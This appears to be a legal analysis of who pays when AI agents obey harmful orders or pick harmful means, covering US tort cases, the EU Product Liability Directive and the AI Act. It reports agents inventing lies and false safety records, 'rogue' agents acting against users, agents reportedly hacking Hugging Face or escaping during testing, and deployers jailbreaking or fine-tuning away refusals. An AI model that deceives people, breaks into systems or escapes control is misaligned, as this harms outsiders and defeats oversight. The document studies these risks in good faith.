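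The claimant also has to show that the alternative design is reasonable, which depends partly on how often it refuses harmless tasks. In the worked example, the conscientious agent costs each deployer about $15,000 more over 100,000 tasks and prevents $4 million of harm if the deployer is harmful. Suppose again that one customer in a hundred is harmful. Switching all hundred to the conscientious agent would then cost about $1.5 million and prevent $4 million of harm, which makes it the better design. If the agent wrongly refused 5% of harmless tasks instead of 0.5%, the switch would cost $10.5 million and the developer could defend leaving refusals out. The break-even false refusal rate is about 1.75%. The claimant therefore needs evidence of how often a rival agent refuses lawful requests, as well as proof that it refuses harmful ones.

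This calculation includes all the harm to outsiders, while a deployer considers only the fraction L that it expects to pay. The calculation also excludes profit from the harmful tasks, which a court should not treat as a benefit of the design. The same agent can therefore be a bad purchase for the deployer and still be the safer design that the developer should supply under the law.

The parents' *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) brings claims for defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence, along with wrongful death and other claims. The parents allege that OpenAI had technology to stop harmful conversations and chose not to use it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that the company used this technology to block users seeking copyrighted material but not in conversations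 about self-harm. An amended complaint in October 2025 added that OpenAI had loosened its refusal rules. The family alleges that OpenAI told ChatGPT in 2022 guidelines to decline to discuss suicide, told it in a 2024 revision to stay in the conversation, and in early 2025 took the subject off its list of disallowed content and asked only for extra care.

If the family can prove this, it would be stronger evidence than a rival's refusal, because the earlier version came from the same developer with the same resources. It would also help answer an objection that the National Law Review attributes to AI developers, that design-defect analysis may not fit language models because nobody can trace an output to a specific piece of programming. A written rule about when to refuse is a design decision that a jury can read. But OpenAI could reply that turning away a suicidal person is itself dangerous,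 which makes the right rule on self-harm debatable. A developer would struggle to make a similar argument for helping to falsify fire-safety records.

No verdict has tested these arguments. In February 2026 a judge coordinated *Raine* with similar suits in the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The National Law Review counted twelve suits in all, and lawyers have kept filing more. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four new private suits that the plaintiffs' lawyers expect to join the proceeding, and eight suits by state attorneys general, all filed on 14 October. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without basis that its products were safe. They also cite "rogue" agents that acted against their users' intentions, and Iowa has a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents.

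*Garcia* and *Raine* offer limited guidance on agents that businesses use. In both, the victim was the user, and the main defendant was the company that offered the chatbot to the public. Neither case required a court to divide a loss between a developer and a separate business that gave the harmful order.

### The deployer's own wrong

The developer in the fire case would argue that the alarm company caused the injury by ordering false records. An intervening fraud or crime can break the chain of causation between a careless party and the victim, but it usually does not when the risk of that wrongdoing is what made the party's conduct careless. An agent's failure to refuse seems to fit this exception, because refusals are meant to stop people from using the agent to do wrong.

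Under the Restatement, a party that failed to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong owes the wrongdoer's share of the damages as well as its own. In a state that follows this rule, the developer would cover what a bankrupt deployer could not pay, which comes close to the residual-manufacturer liability that Hay and Spier recommend. But many states have cut back joint liability, and there the developer might owe only the percentage that a jury assigns to it.

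The tenant may find it harder to show that a refusal would have made any difference, because the manager could have typed the false inspections into the log himself in a few minutes. If he would have done so, the agent's compliance did not cause the injury. The claim is stronger where the company could not easily have done the harm without a compliant agent, as with ten thousand deceptive calls in an afternoon. When a company can easily get the work done another way, the case against the developer is therefore weaker, and a refusal also protects outsiders less.

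Some pending cases involve harm to someone other than the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. His mother's estate is suing in the coordinated California proceeding, and Soelberg's estate is suing in federal court. In April a judge refused to dismiss or pause the federal case, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling concerned the overlap between the two lawsuits, so it does not settle whether the killing broke the chain of causation.

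### Losses that are only financial

The alarm customer faces a simpler obstacle to suing the developer, because she lost only money. Product liability covers injuries to people and damage to property other than the product itself, but generally not financial loss alone. Negligence law has a similar bar with more exceptions. In 2019, California's Supreme Court held that businesses that lost income because of a huge gas leak near Los Angeles could not recover it in negligence from the gas company. The customer who kept paying for an alarm would probably also fail against the developer, even if every competing agent would have refused to lie to her.

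This rule removes a large part of what a business might order an agent to do. Invented fees, false debts, fake reviews and misleading sales calls all cost people money without injuring anybody. For such harm, the missing-refusal claim gives developers little reason to build conscientious agents. (The revised EU Product Liability Directive has its own limits on the kinds of damage it covers.)

The bar protects a company much less when it lies deliberately, because American courts generally allow fraud claims for financial loss. When an agent is ordered to commit commercial fraud, the law therefore tends to exempt the developer from liability but leave the deployer exposed.

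A successful design-defect claim adds to the developer's liability but not the deployer's, because strict product liability applies to those who make and sell products, and the alarm company only uses one. The deployer can still end up paying if the developer raises its price or sues the deployer for contribution. A developer that hosts the agent would be well placed to sue, since it may have the manager's instructions on its servers and more money for lawyers than a tenant has. But it would be suing its own customer, which could scare off others.

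### When the deployer gave the order

The customer can sue the alarm company over the invented fee under ordinary fraud law. The manager knew the statement was false and meant her to rely on it, and she lost money because she did. This is fraud whether the company delivers the lie by letter, through an employee or through an AI agent. The company is vicariously liable for the manager's fraud because he was doing his job at the time.

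Existing law is strictest when the deployer intended the harm. Liability insurance commonly excludes deliberate wrongdoing, and a party that committed an intentional wrong usually cannot make others contribute to the damages. In the worked example, the deployer would then pay every successful claim in full, which would raise L, the share of the harm it expects to pay, from 3% to 12%. Courts can also award punitive damages. If 12% of harms lead to a successful claim, total damages of about 8.3 times the harm would make the deployer's expected payment equal to the full harm.

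But a company can avoid this liability without a conscientious agent. At 12%, each harmful task brings an expected award of $6,000 against a profit of $5,000, so the cheapest response is to stop giving the order. Refusals become valuable when the people who order the harm don't pay for it. A manager on a retention bonus may gain from the lie while head office pays the damages. Head office might then pay for an agent that refuses harmful orders from its own managers, much as companies pay for accounting controls that stop employees from approving their own expenses. Fraud liability should therefore create demand for conscientious agents mainly in large companies that do not fully trust their staff, and much less in small firms whose owners give the orders.

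Deployers have also tried to blame the agent itself. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, the airline's chatbot had told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada suggested in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate.

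The decision directly raises the deployer's exposure, with no developer involved. But it doesn't bind other courts, and the award was about C$812, including interest and fees. Few customers would go to a tribunal for that amount, so a company could lose every such case and still have a very low L.

### Choosing and supervising the agent

When the deployer sets only a target and the agent picks the harmful means, the customer cannot rely on a fraud claim. American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as a legal agent, so it is awkward to hold the deployer vicariously liable as if the software were its employee. According to PYMNTS's summary of an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, courts are likely to ask whether the deployer authorised the system's conduct. A company that asked only for fewer cancellations can deny that it authorised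 the agent's lie.

That leaves negligence, for which Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* lists what courts may examine: how carefully the company selected its AI vendor, tested the agent before deployment, monitored its outputs, kept humans in oversight and responded to incidents. Of these, vendor selection bears most directly on which agent a company buys. One precedent is the rule that a business can be liable for physical harm if it carelessly hires an incompetent contractor. A claimant would argue that the alarm company knew or should have known that its agent tended to use dishonest means, and that a better one was available at a reasonable price.

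Here the rival's refusal is evidence against the buyer. The buyer could not defend itself by showing that most companies used compliant agents. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry can lag behind in adopting a sensible precaution.

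A deployer can save more by buying a conscientious agent under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose the worked example's 100 harmful tasks are all cases where the agent would choose harmful means, and the deployer bears the whole of each award. Under strict liability, the conscientious agent saves the deployer $480,000 in expected damages, because it stops 80 of the 100 harms and the deployer still pays for the other 20. Under negligence, a deployer that has taken reasonable care owes nothing for those 20 either, so it saves $600,000. This assumes that a court would accept the choice of agent as sufficient care, but courts may expect supervision as well.

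There are several reasons why negligent selection may have less effect than these numbers suggest:

- The claimant has to prove what the deployer should have known, which is difficult if nobody publishes how often an agent uses harmful means. A developer that clearly warns deployers of the risk would reduce its own exposure and make it harder for them to plead ignorance.
- The standard of care is still unsettled. Frankfurt Kurnit points out that conduct which seems reasonable today, such as running fairly autonomous agents with limited oversight, may count as negligent once best practices mature.
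- The bar on purely financial loss applies to many negligence claims. A customer who received false information may get round it, as in *Moffatt*, but a competitor who lost business usually could not.

This makes it legally safer for a company to set a target than to order a lie, and Köbis and colleagues found that people are already more willing to set the target. A company that sets a 3% cancellation target faces a negligence claim that may be hard to prove. An explicit order to lie would have exposed it to fraud claims and punitive damages. A negligent-selection claim could narrow that gap, and unlike the design-defect claim, it puts the loss on the company that chose the agent.

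### Whose act it is

Two American cases outside tort law suggest different answers to whether an AI system's supplier or the company using it is responsible for what the system does. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claims that Workday's screening software discriminated against him at many employers that used it. In July 2024, a federal court in California allowed him to sue Workday as the employers' agent, meaning a company acting on their behalf. The employers had allegedly delegated the task of rejecting applicants to Workday, and the court saw no reason to treat delegation to software differently from delegation to people. In May 2025, it let the age-discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

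The ruling concerns federal discrimination statutes and does not establish that anyone discriminated. It adds the developer as a defendant without releasing the employers. Applicants can find and sue one developer more easily than hundreds of employers, so the developer may pay most of the damages.

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a federal appeals court treated the user as the one who acts when an AI assistant shops on Amazon. The assistant, part of Perplexity's Comet browser, takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and won a preliminary injunction, which the Ninth Circuit lifted on 4 August 2026. The court found that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, and that the user accessed Amazon's computers with the assistant's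 help (WSGR Data Advisor, *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision*, 2026). It wrote that the assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). In September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the assistant (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

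If courts applied this reasoning to tort claims, it would favour developers and expose deployers to liability. Courts would treat the alarm company as the caller because it directed the tool. But the judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what its assistant does. They also relied on the principle that courts should read ambiguous criminal statutes narrowly, which has no equivalent in an ordinary negligence case.

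The technical set-up mattered as well. WSGR Data Advisor advises companies that operate such agents to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents visit. An agent that places phone calls from its developer's servers might not be treated the same way. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman notes that a provider that does too much for its users may cross an undefined line and become the legally relevant actor. A developer could reduce its legal exposure by moving the agent onto the customer's machine, without changing which tasks the agent refuses.

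### Autonomy and the case for ordinary tort law

English law has few decisions on AI, but in 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a non-binding statement on liability for AI harms. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* interprets the statement as meaning that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. In the passage it quotes, the taskforce includes deployers too, saying it is highly likely that "a developer and/or deployer" would be liable for harm an AI system causes when acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Much depends on the system's capabilities and on how closely someone supervised it or should have supervised it.

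The taskforce, however, thinks an AI developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses the system, unless it was obviously dangerous or they could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the system's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for them to be liable. If a deployer orders an agent to lie, then, English law would mostly make the deployer bear the loss as the wrongdoer. The exception for preventable misuse could matter for a developer that hosts the agent and could have trained it to refuse, but most agents run on general-purpose models, for which the taskforce would require the most extreme circumstances.

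The think tank interface argues for a similar shift as agents become more autonomous, and cites the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which moves responsibility from the person in the car to the company behind the driving system. The comparison works best when the agent chose the harmful means itself. A passenger in a self-driving car does not usually profit from a crash, but a deployer may profit from the harm its agent does to outsiders. If the deployer's liability fell as autonomy rose, it would have even more reason to set a target and let the agent choose how to meet it. *Acting with AI* (2026) identifies control, authorisation, reliance, foreseeability and deviation from the assigned task as the factors that matter when an agent causes harm. The deployer authorised the false inspections and the agent did not deviate from its task, so these two factors favour holding the deployer liable however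 autonomous the agent was.

Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI agents largely resemble traditional products and that existing tort rules need targeted changes rather than a new regime. He disputes the view that AI is too opaque and unpredictable for ordinary tort law. He compares the difficulty of proving what an AI system caused with medical malpractice cases, which courts have found ways to decide even though nobody can be sure how a patient would have fared with better treatment.

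The argument is convincing about harmful orders, where the agent is only a new way of committing an old legal wrong. Herbosch notes, among other difficulties with AI, that its benefits may go to people other than those who would pay for its harms, so full liability could discourage useful systems. The reverse is true of a deployer that orders fraud, which keeps the benefit while outsiders bear the losses. But even with adequate doctrine, L may be too low, because many victims never discover the lie or have lost too little to sue.

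One of Herbosch's proposed refinements is that courts treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which could affect conscientious agents in particular. In American law, a product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, and the manufacturer is liable however careful it was. A developer that designs its agent to refuse fraud, but trains it on data that fail to achieve this, could then be strictly liable each time the agent complies. If the developer never intended the agent to refuse, complying would not be a departure from the design, and someone harmed would still have to prove that a safer design was feasible.

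## The revised EU Product Liability Directive

European law will give injured people a more direct claim against the developer. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), or Directive (EU) 2024/2853, replaces rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products, including software, and applies to products that reach the EU market or are first used there after 8 December 2026. Older agents stay under the old rules until an update changes them enough to count as new products.

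Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and some will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from less than four months before the deadline, lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve states had draft laws, seven were at an earlier stage, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's parliament then passed its law in October (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria's parliament still had no government bill five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Directives bind governments rather than companies, so where the national law is late, a victim has to sue under the old rules and may have a separate claim against the state for the delay.

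### Who can claim, and for what

The directive settles a question for Europe that *Garcia* left open in America by treating software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's machine or on a remote server. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Information is not a product under the directive, and the EU's Court of Justice reached the same view under the old rules in 2021, in a case about a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer might therefore argue that a false smoke-detector log is only information. The tenant hurt in the fire could answer that the defective product is the program that wrote the log.

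Any natural person can claim, whether or not they bought the product, so the tenant qualifies. A company cannot claim for its own losses, although an insurer that has compensated a victim can take over the victim's claim.

Article 6 limits compensation to death or personal injury, damage to property, and destruction or corruption of data. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. Property used only for professional purposes does not count, and neither do data with any professional use. Victims can recover financial losses that result from these harms, such as lost wages. Januschewsky notes that the old €500 deductible for property damage disappears, which makes small claims a little more worthwhile.

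The directive does not cover financial loss, privacy violations or discrimination on their own. The alarm customer who paid for months because of an invented fee gets nothing. A job applicant whom an agent rejected because of his age could claim only if the rejection also caused a listed harm, such as a recognised psychological illness. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) illustrates the exclusion of financial loss with JPMorgan, which leaves losses from its AI agent with the customer. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be strictly liable for injuries to people, but not for their purely financial losses.

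Most commercial fraud therefore falls outside product liability in Europe, as it does in America. The directive matters when an agent is ordered to do something that endangers people's health, homes or personal files, such as faking safety inspections or calling debtors so relentlessly that someone becomes ill.

### Whether an obedient agent is defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect. Under the directive's recitals, which guide courts but don't bind them, the test is what the public at large is entitled to expect, so a particular deployer's preference for an agent that does whatever it is told is irrelevant. Courts consider all the circumstances, including how the developer presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it, and whether it can learn after release.

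An agent that chooses harmful means on its own fits this test well. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. If the manager asks only for a complete inspection log and the agent invents the missing inspections, the tenant has a strong case.

Whether an agent is defective is much less clear when the manager ordered the false entries and the agent obeyed. Several parts of the text favour the tenant. The recitals refer to a legitimate expectation that software will be designed to prevent hazardous behaviour. Under them, a product may also be defective if a third party can exploit a weakness in its security. Hacking is a crime, so the developer cannot escape liability merely because the manager's order was illegal. A warning also cannot make a defective product safe, so a ban on fraud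 in the terms of use would not be enough to clear the developer.

The developer can reply that foreseeable use includes misuse only if the misuse is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". The recital's examples are a machine operator who loses concentration and the behaviour of children, neither of which resembles falsifying safety records. Another recital limits foreseeable use to what could result from lawful and readily predictable behaviour, although that passage explains a rule about proof and may not apply to all of Article 7. The hacking comparison is also imperfect, because a hacker turns a product against its user, and here the manager is the user. A court might see an agent as a more capable word processor, and people don't expect a word processor to refuse to type a false certificate.

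The developer's argument seems stronger for routine office work, where an order rarely shows that anyone could get hurt. The tenant's seems stronger when the order itself makes the danger plain, because an agent that understands an instruction to fake fire-safety checks can recognise the risk, unlike a word processor. The Court of Justice will probably have to decide, and its decision may depend on what agents commonly do by then. A claimant can more easily show that the public is entitled to expect refusal if most agents on sale refuse such orders. But if selection has made compliant agents the norm, the developer can argue that people know agents do as they are told.

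Evidence that a single rival agent refuses the same work carries less weight under the directive than it would in an American court. Article 7 provides that a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so the tenant would need to show that people generally expect agents to refuse. But developers may find it harder in Europe to defend an agent's failure to refuse by arguing that a stricter agent would also turn away lawful work. The recitals tie defectiveness to safety and not to fitness for use, while American design-defect law weighs the two against each other. A European court could still consider false refusals among "all circumstances", but they would be less central than in American law.

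Developers also have a defence if the state of scientific knowledge made a defect impossible to discover. This defence is unlikely to help with harmful compliance, because researchers already measure it with benchmarks such as AgentHarm. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude the defence altogether.

### Disclosure and presumptions

A tenant who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. That could include the developer's tests of how often the agent obeyed dangerous orders and its written rules on when the agent should refuse. According to the recitals, a defendant may also have to compile new documents from its data. Courts must protect trade secrets, but a developer cannot use secrecy to withhold everything.

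This right to disclosure applies only between the parties to the lawsuit. The alarm company is not a defendant in the product claim, and the directive leaves disclosure by outsiders to national law. If the developer hosts the agent, it may have a copy of the manager's instruction, which is the most important document in the case. If the agent ran on the alarm company's own machines, the parties could be unable to obtain the instruction under these rules.

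The tenant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but Article 10 makes this easier. A court must presume a defect in any of three situations:

- The developer fails to disclose evidence that it had to disclose.
- The agent breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm. The recitals include a failure to provide legally required logging.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

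If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes causation too. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The developer can rebut each presumption. Reed Smith reports that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive because member states generally cannot provide more or less protection than it does.

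These rules help most when nobody can tell why an agent did something, and less when the agent simply obeyed, because it has not malfunctioned in any obvious way. The tenant may know exactly what the manager typed and what the agent did. The dispute is then over whether the public is entitled to expect a refusal, which a presumption about technical facts cannot settle. The second presumption would help if other legislation required agents to refuse dangerous orders, since breaking that requirement would count as evidence of a defect.

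### The manager's part in the harm

If the court finds the agent defective, the developer can't reduce what it owes the tenant by pointing out that the alarm company's manager is far more to blame. Under Article 13, the manufacturer owes the full amount when a defect and a third party's conduct together caused the damage. Only the fault of the victim, or of somebody for whom the victim is responsible, can reduce that amount. The developer could still argue, as in America, that the manager would have faked the log anyway.

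The rule goes further than the law in the many American states that have cut back joint liability. It resembles the residual manufacturer liability that Hay and Spier favour, except that the tenant need not pursue the wrongdoer first. After paying, the developer can try to recover money from the alarm company under national law. The developer cannot limit its liability to the tenant by contract, and member states cannot cap that liability.

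### When a deployer becomes a manufacturer

The alarm company is not liable under the directive if it only bought a finished agent and used it. Article 8 makes manufacturers liable, including makers of defective components such as an underlying AI model. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer and authorised representative are liable alongside it. Distributors and online platforms are liable in some circumstances. Article 8 does not cover businesses that only use a product, although victims can still sue them for fraud or negligence under national law.

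A deployer can nevertheless become a manufacturer, and small technical differences may decide whether it does.

| What the company does | Is it a manufacturer? |
|---|---|
| Buys a finished agent and gives it orders | No |
| Writes standing instructions for a finished agent | Probably not |
| Trains the refusals out of an agent it has downloaded | Probably |
| Trains the refusals out of an agent on the developer's servers | Uncertain |
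| Builds an agent for its own use | Yes |
| Sells an agent under its own name | Yes |

Building an agent in-house may become the most common of these routes. The definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, so a company that combines another firm's model with its own tools and software can be liable for the resulting agent. This also narrows a gap left by the exemption for free and open-source software supplied outside any business activity. A company that builds a commercial product on an exempt model is liable for the model's defects, even though the model's maker is not.

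Under Article 8, a company also becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Product-safety law sometimes defines which changes are substantial. Where it does not, a change is substantial under Article 4 if it both alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or raises the level of risk.

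Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. If the alarm company fine-tunes a downloaded agent until it stops refusing dangerous orders, it raises the risk and changes the agent's performance, since the agent now completes tasks it used to decline. The directive's text does not settle whether this change counts as foreseen by the developer. Developers know that people strip refusals out of models, and a careful one will discuss this in its risk assessment. Read literally, the definition would then let the alarm company escape liability because the developer had anticipated the company's misconduct. A better reading is that a change counts as foreseen only if the assessment covered it as an acceptable part of the product's life, which no sensible developer would say about removing its safeguards.

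Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that companies that substantially modify general-purpose models become manufacturers under the directive. They propose a test that considers both how much computing power the modification used and whether it introduces or amplifies risks. The risk criterion is essential because removing refusals can take very little computing power. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) summarises their scheme as treating system prompts and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial modifications, and heavier fine-tuning and jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards) as substantial ones.

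A system prompt is a deployer's standing instructions to an agent. Writing one is a normal use of the product that developers expect, so an ordinary prompt should not turn a deployer into a manufacturer. A prompt written to defeat refusals is harder to classify because it is also a jailbreak. It might have the same effect as retraining, and the directive's definition depends on a change's effects, not on the technique. But the tenant could argue that an agent whose refusals disappear after a paragraph of text was defective when the developer sold it. If that argument succeeded, the developer would be liable even though the deployer wrote the prompt.

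Liability also depends on who controls the product. A manufacturer keeps control if it authorises or consents to a modification, or if it can still supply updates. MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* calls this the tricky part for model developers that want to blame a later modification, because they must prove it happened outside their control. If the alarm company retrains the agent on its own machines, the modification is probably outside the developer's control. If it uses the developer's fine-tuning service, the developer can still update the model and may have consented to the training, so the developer could remain liable and the alarm company might not become a manufacturer. The developer would reply that it consented to fine-tuning in general, not to removing refusals.

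Chambers' *The EU's Approach to AI Liability* warns that deployers can also inadvertently assume a manufacturer's liability through an unauthorised modification. A company that retrains an agent to be more polite might weaken its refusals without noticing. It has a defence if it can prove that the damage relates to a part of the product that its modification did not affect, but this may be very hard to prove for a neural network. A deeper problem, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), is that European product law assumes a modification is a single event, whereas agents adapt continuously.

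Hacker and Holweg suggest a practical way to divide responsibility. If the developer keeps the original version of the agent, anyone can give it the same task and see whether it behaves the same way. If the original refuses the manager's order and the alarm company's modified version obeys, the fault probably lies in the modification. Reliable refusal therefore gives the developer evidence for shifting the loss to a deployer that tampered with the agent, evidence it would lack if the agent had never refused.

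### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have applied to deployers as well. It would have made negligence easier to prove under national law without introducing strict liability. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) describes the proposal's main tool, a presumption that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's output. The claimant would first have had to show that the defendant had broken a relevant legal duty, that the breach had probably influenced the output, and that the output, or the lack of one, had led to the damage.

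A deployer of a high-risk system could commit the relevant breach by failing to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, or suspend it when necessary. The proposal also covered any damage that national law recognised, including purely financial loss, and companies could have brought claims under it too. It would therefore have covered much of what the Product Liability Directive leaves out.

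The presumption would have added little where a manager ordered a lie, because the link between the order and the lie is obvious. It would have helped mainly where the company sets a target, does not supervise the agent, and later denies that its carelessness contributed to the result. Even then, the alarm customer might not have gained much, because a customer-service agent would usually not be high-risk, and for systems that are not high-risk the presumption applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove. If such a rule doubled the share of successful claims in the worked example from 12% to 24%, L would rise from 3% to 6%, still well below the 10.4% needed when each harmful task earns $5,000.

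The Commission announced the withdrawal in its February 2025 work programme, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) dates the formal withdrawal to 6 October 2025 and says the Commission withdrew the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement between the Parliament and member states' governments.

Incidents in 2026 reopened the debate. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face over the summer, and the Commission began looking into agent hacks involving OpenAI and Anthropic. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a European Parliament debate on 22 October in which Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI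 Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, had taken a similar position at a summit in Dublin the week before. The division does not strictly follow party lines. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, includes the centre-right member Axel Voss among those who think the incidents exposed gaps in the law.

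The Product Liability Directive does have gaps. It gives Hugging Face no claim, because Hugging Face is a company, and it may not cover an agent that escapes during testing, because the agent may not yet be on the market. But the new proposals mainly concern developers. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability act that covers the development and testing of AI, which would do little about a business that buys a finished agent and tells it to lie. The parts of the 2022 proposal that dealt with deployers' supervision would be more relevant to what businesses buy.

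### Which company has a reason to change

The directive mainly changes the developer's incentives, and only for harms to people, their property and their data. A developer that may owe the full damages for a fire has a reason to train its agent to refuse to fake safety inspections, but the directive gives it no comparable reason to train the agent to refuse to invent a cancellation fee. If courts decide that obeying a harmful order is not a defect, the incentive to prevent covered harms will apply only where the agent itself chooses harmful means.

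The directive affects a deployer that buys a finished agent only through the agent's price, the range of agents on sale, and any attempt by the developer to recover damages it has paid. For injuries, the directive might reduce what the deployer pays. The tenant has to prove fraud or negligence to win against the alarm company, but can win against the developer without proving fault, and can use the directive's disclosure rules and presumptions to do so. If the tenant therefore sues only the developer, and the developer chooses not to sue its customer, the alarm company pays nothing even though it gave the order.

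Deployers that remove an agent's refusals themselves can be strictly liable for the harm it does. Suppose the harms in the worked example are injuries and 12% of them still lead to a successful claim. A company that has trained the refusals out of a downloaded agent would then face expected damages of $6,000 for each harmful task, against a profit of $5,000, and the victim would not need to prove that it was careless. The company could avoid this strict liability by buying an agent that never refused. The directive therefore discourages deployers from removing refusals, but it relies on developers to stop selling agents without them.

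## What the EU AI Act requires of deployers

The EU AI Act puts duties directly on deployers, including those that only buy a finished agent and use it. The Act, adopted in 2024, is a regulation, so it binds companies without national laws to implement it. Authorities enforce it mainly with fines. It also covers companies outside the EU if people in the EU use the output of their AI systems, so an alarm company in Texas whose agent phones customers in Spain would have to comply.

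If breaches of the Act are costly enough, a deployer benefits from an agent that refuses to commit them. But as of December 2026, most of the Act's detailed duties for deployers do not yet apply.

### Which duties apply now

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed requirements because of, according to its preamble, late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

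| Deployer's duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Avoid banned practices, such as harmful manipulation (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 |
| Support staff in learning about AI (Article 4) | 2 February 2025, in weaker form since July 2026 |
| Be transparent, for example by labelling deepfakes (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| Not use AI to make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent (Article 5) | 2 December 2026 |
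| High-risk duties for sensitive uses such as hiring (Article 26) | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Article 26) | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

A high-risk system already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly, and so are new copies of the same model. A deployer could avoid the high-risk duties by keeping an older agent, but developers update agents so often that few are likely to stay exempt for long. Systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. The bans in Article 5 apply to both old and new systems.

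### Deceiving and exploiting customers

Article 5 bans the use of AI systems that deploy "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" only if they meet three conditions, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The technique must materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, if this distorts their behaviour and significant harm is likely.

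The lie about the $600 cancellation fee is deceptive and changes the decision of a customer who is 82, but she may not suffer the significant harm that Article 5 requires. A few months of alarm fees might be significant for someone on a very small pension, but probably not for most customers. The harms in the worked example, at $50,000 each, would easily qualify. Article 5 therefore adds most for serious frauds and least for small losses, which victims also rarely sue over.

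Under tort law, a company takes less legal risk by giving an agent a target than by ordering it to lie. Article 5 narrows that difference because its bans on deception and on exploiting age apply whether distorting people's behaviour is the system's objective or only its effect. If a manager asks for fewer cancellations and the agent starts frightening elderly customers into staying, the company could break the ban on exploiting age even though nobody at the company intended it. The ban on deception is harder to apply because it depends on purpose, and it is unclear whose purpose counts when the agent invents the lie.

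### Refusal training in the new bans

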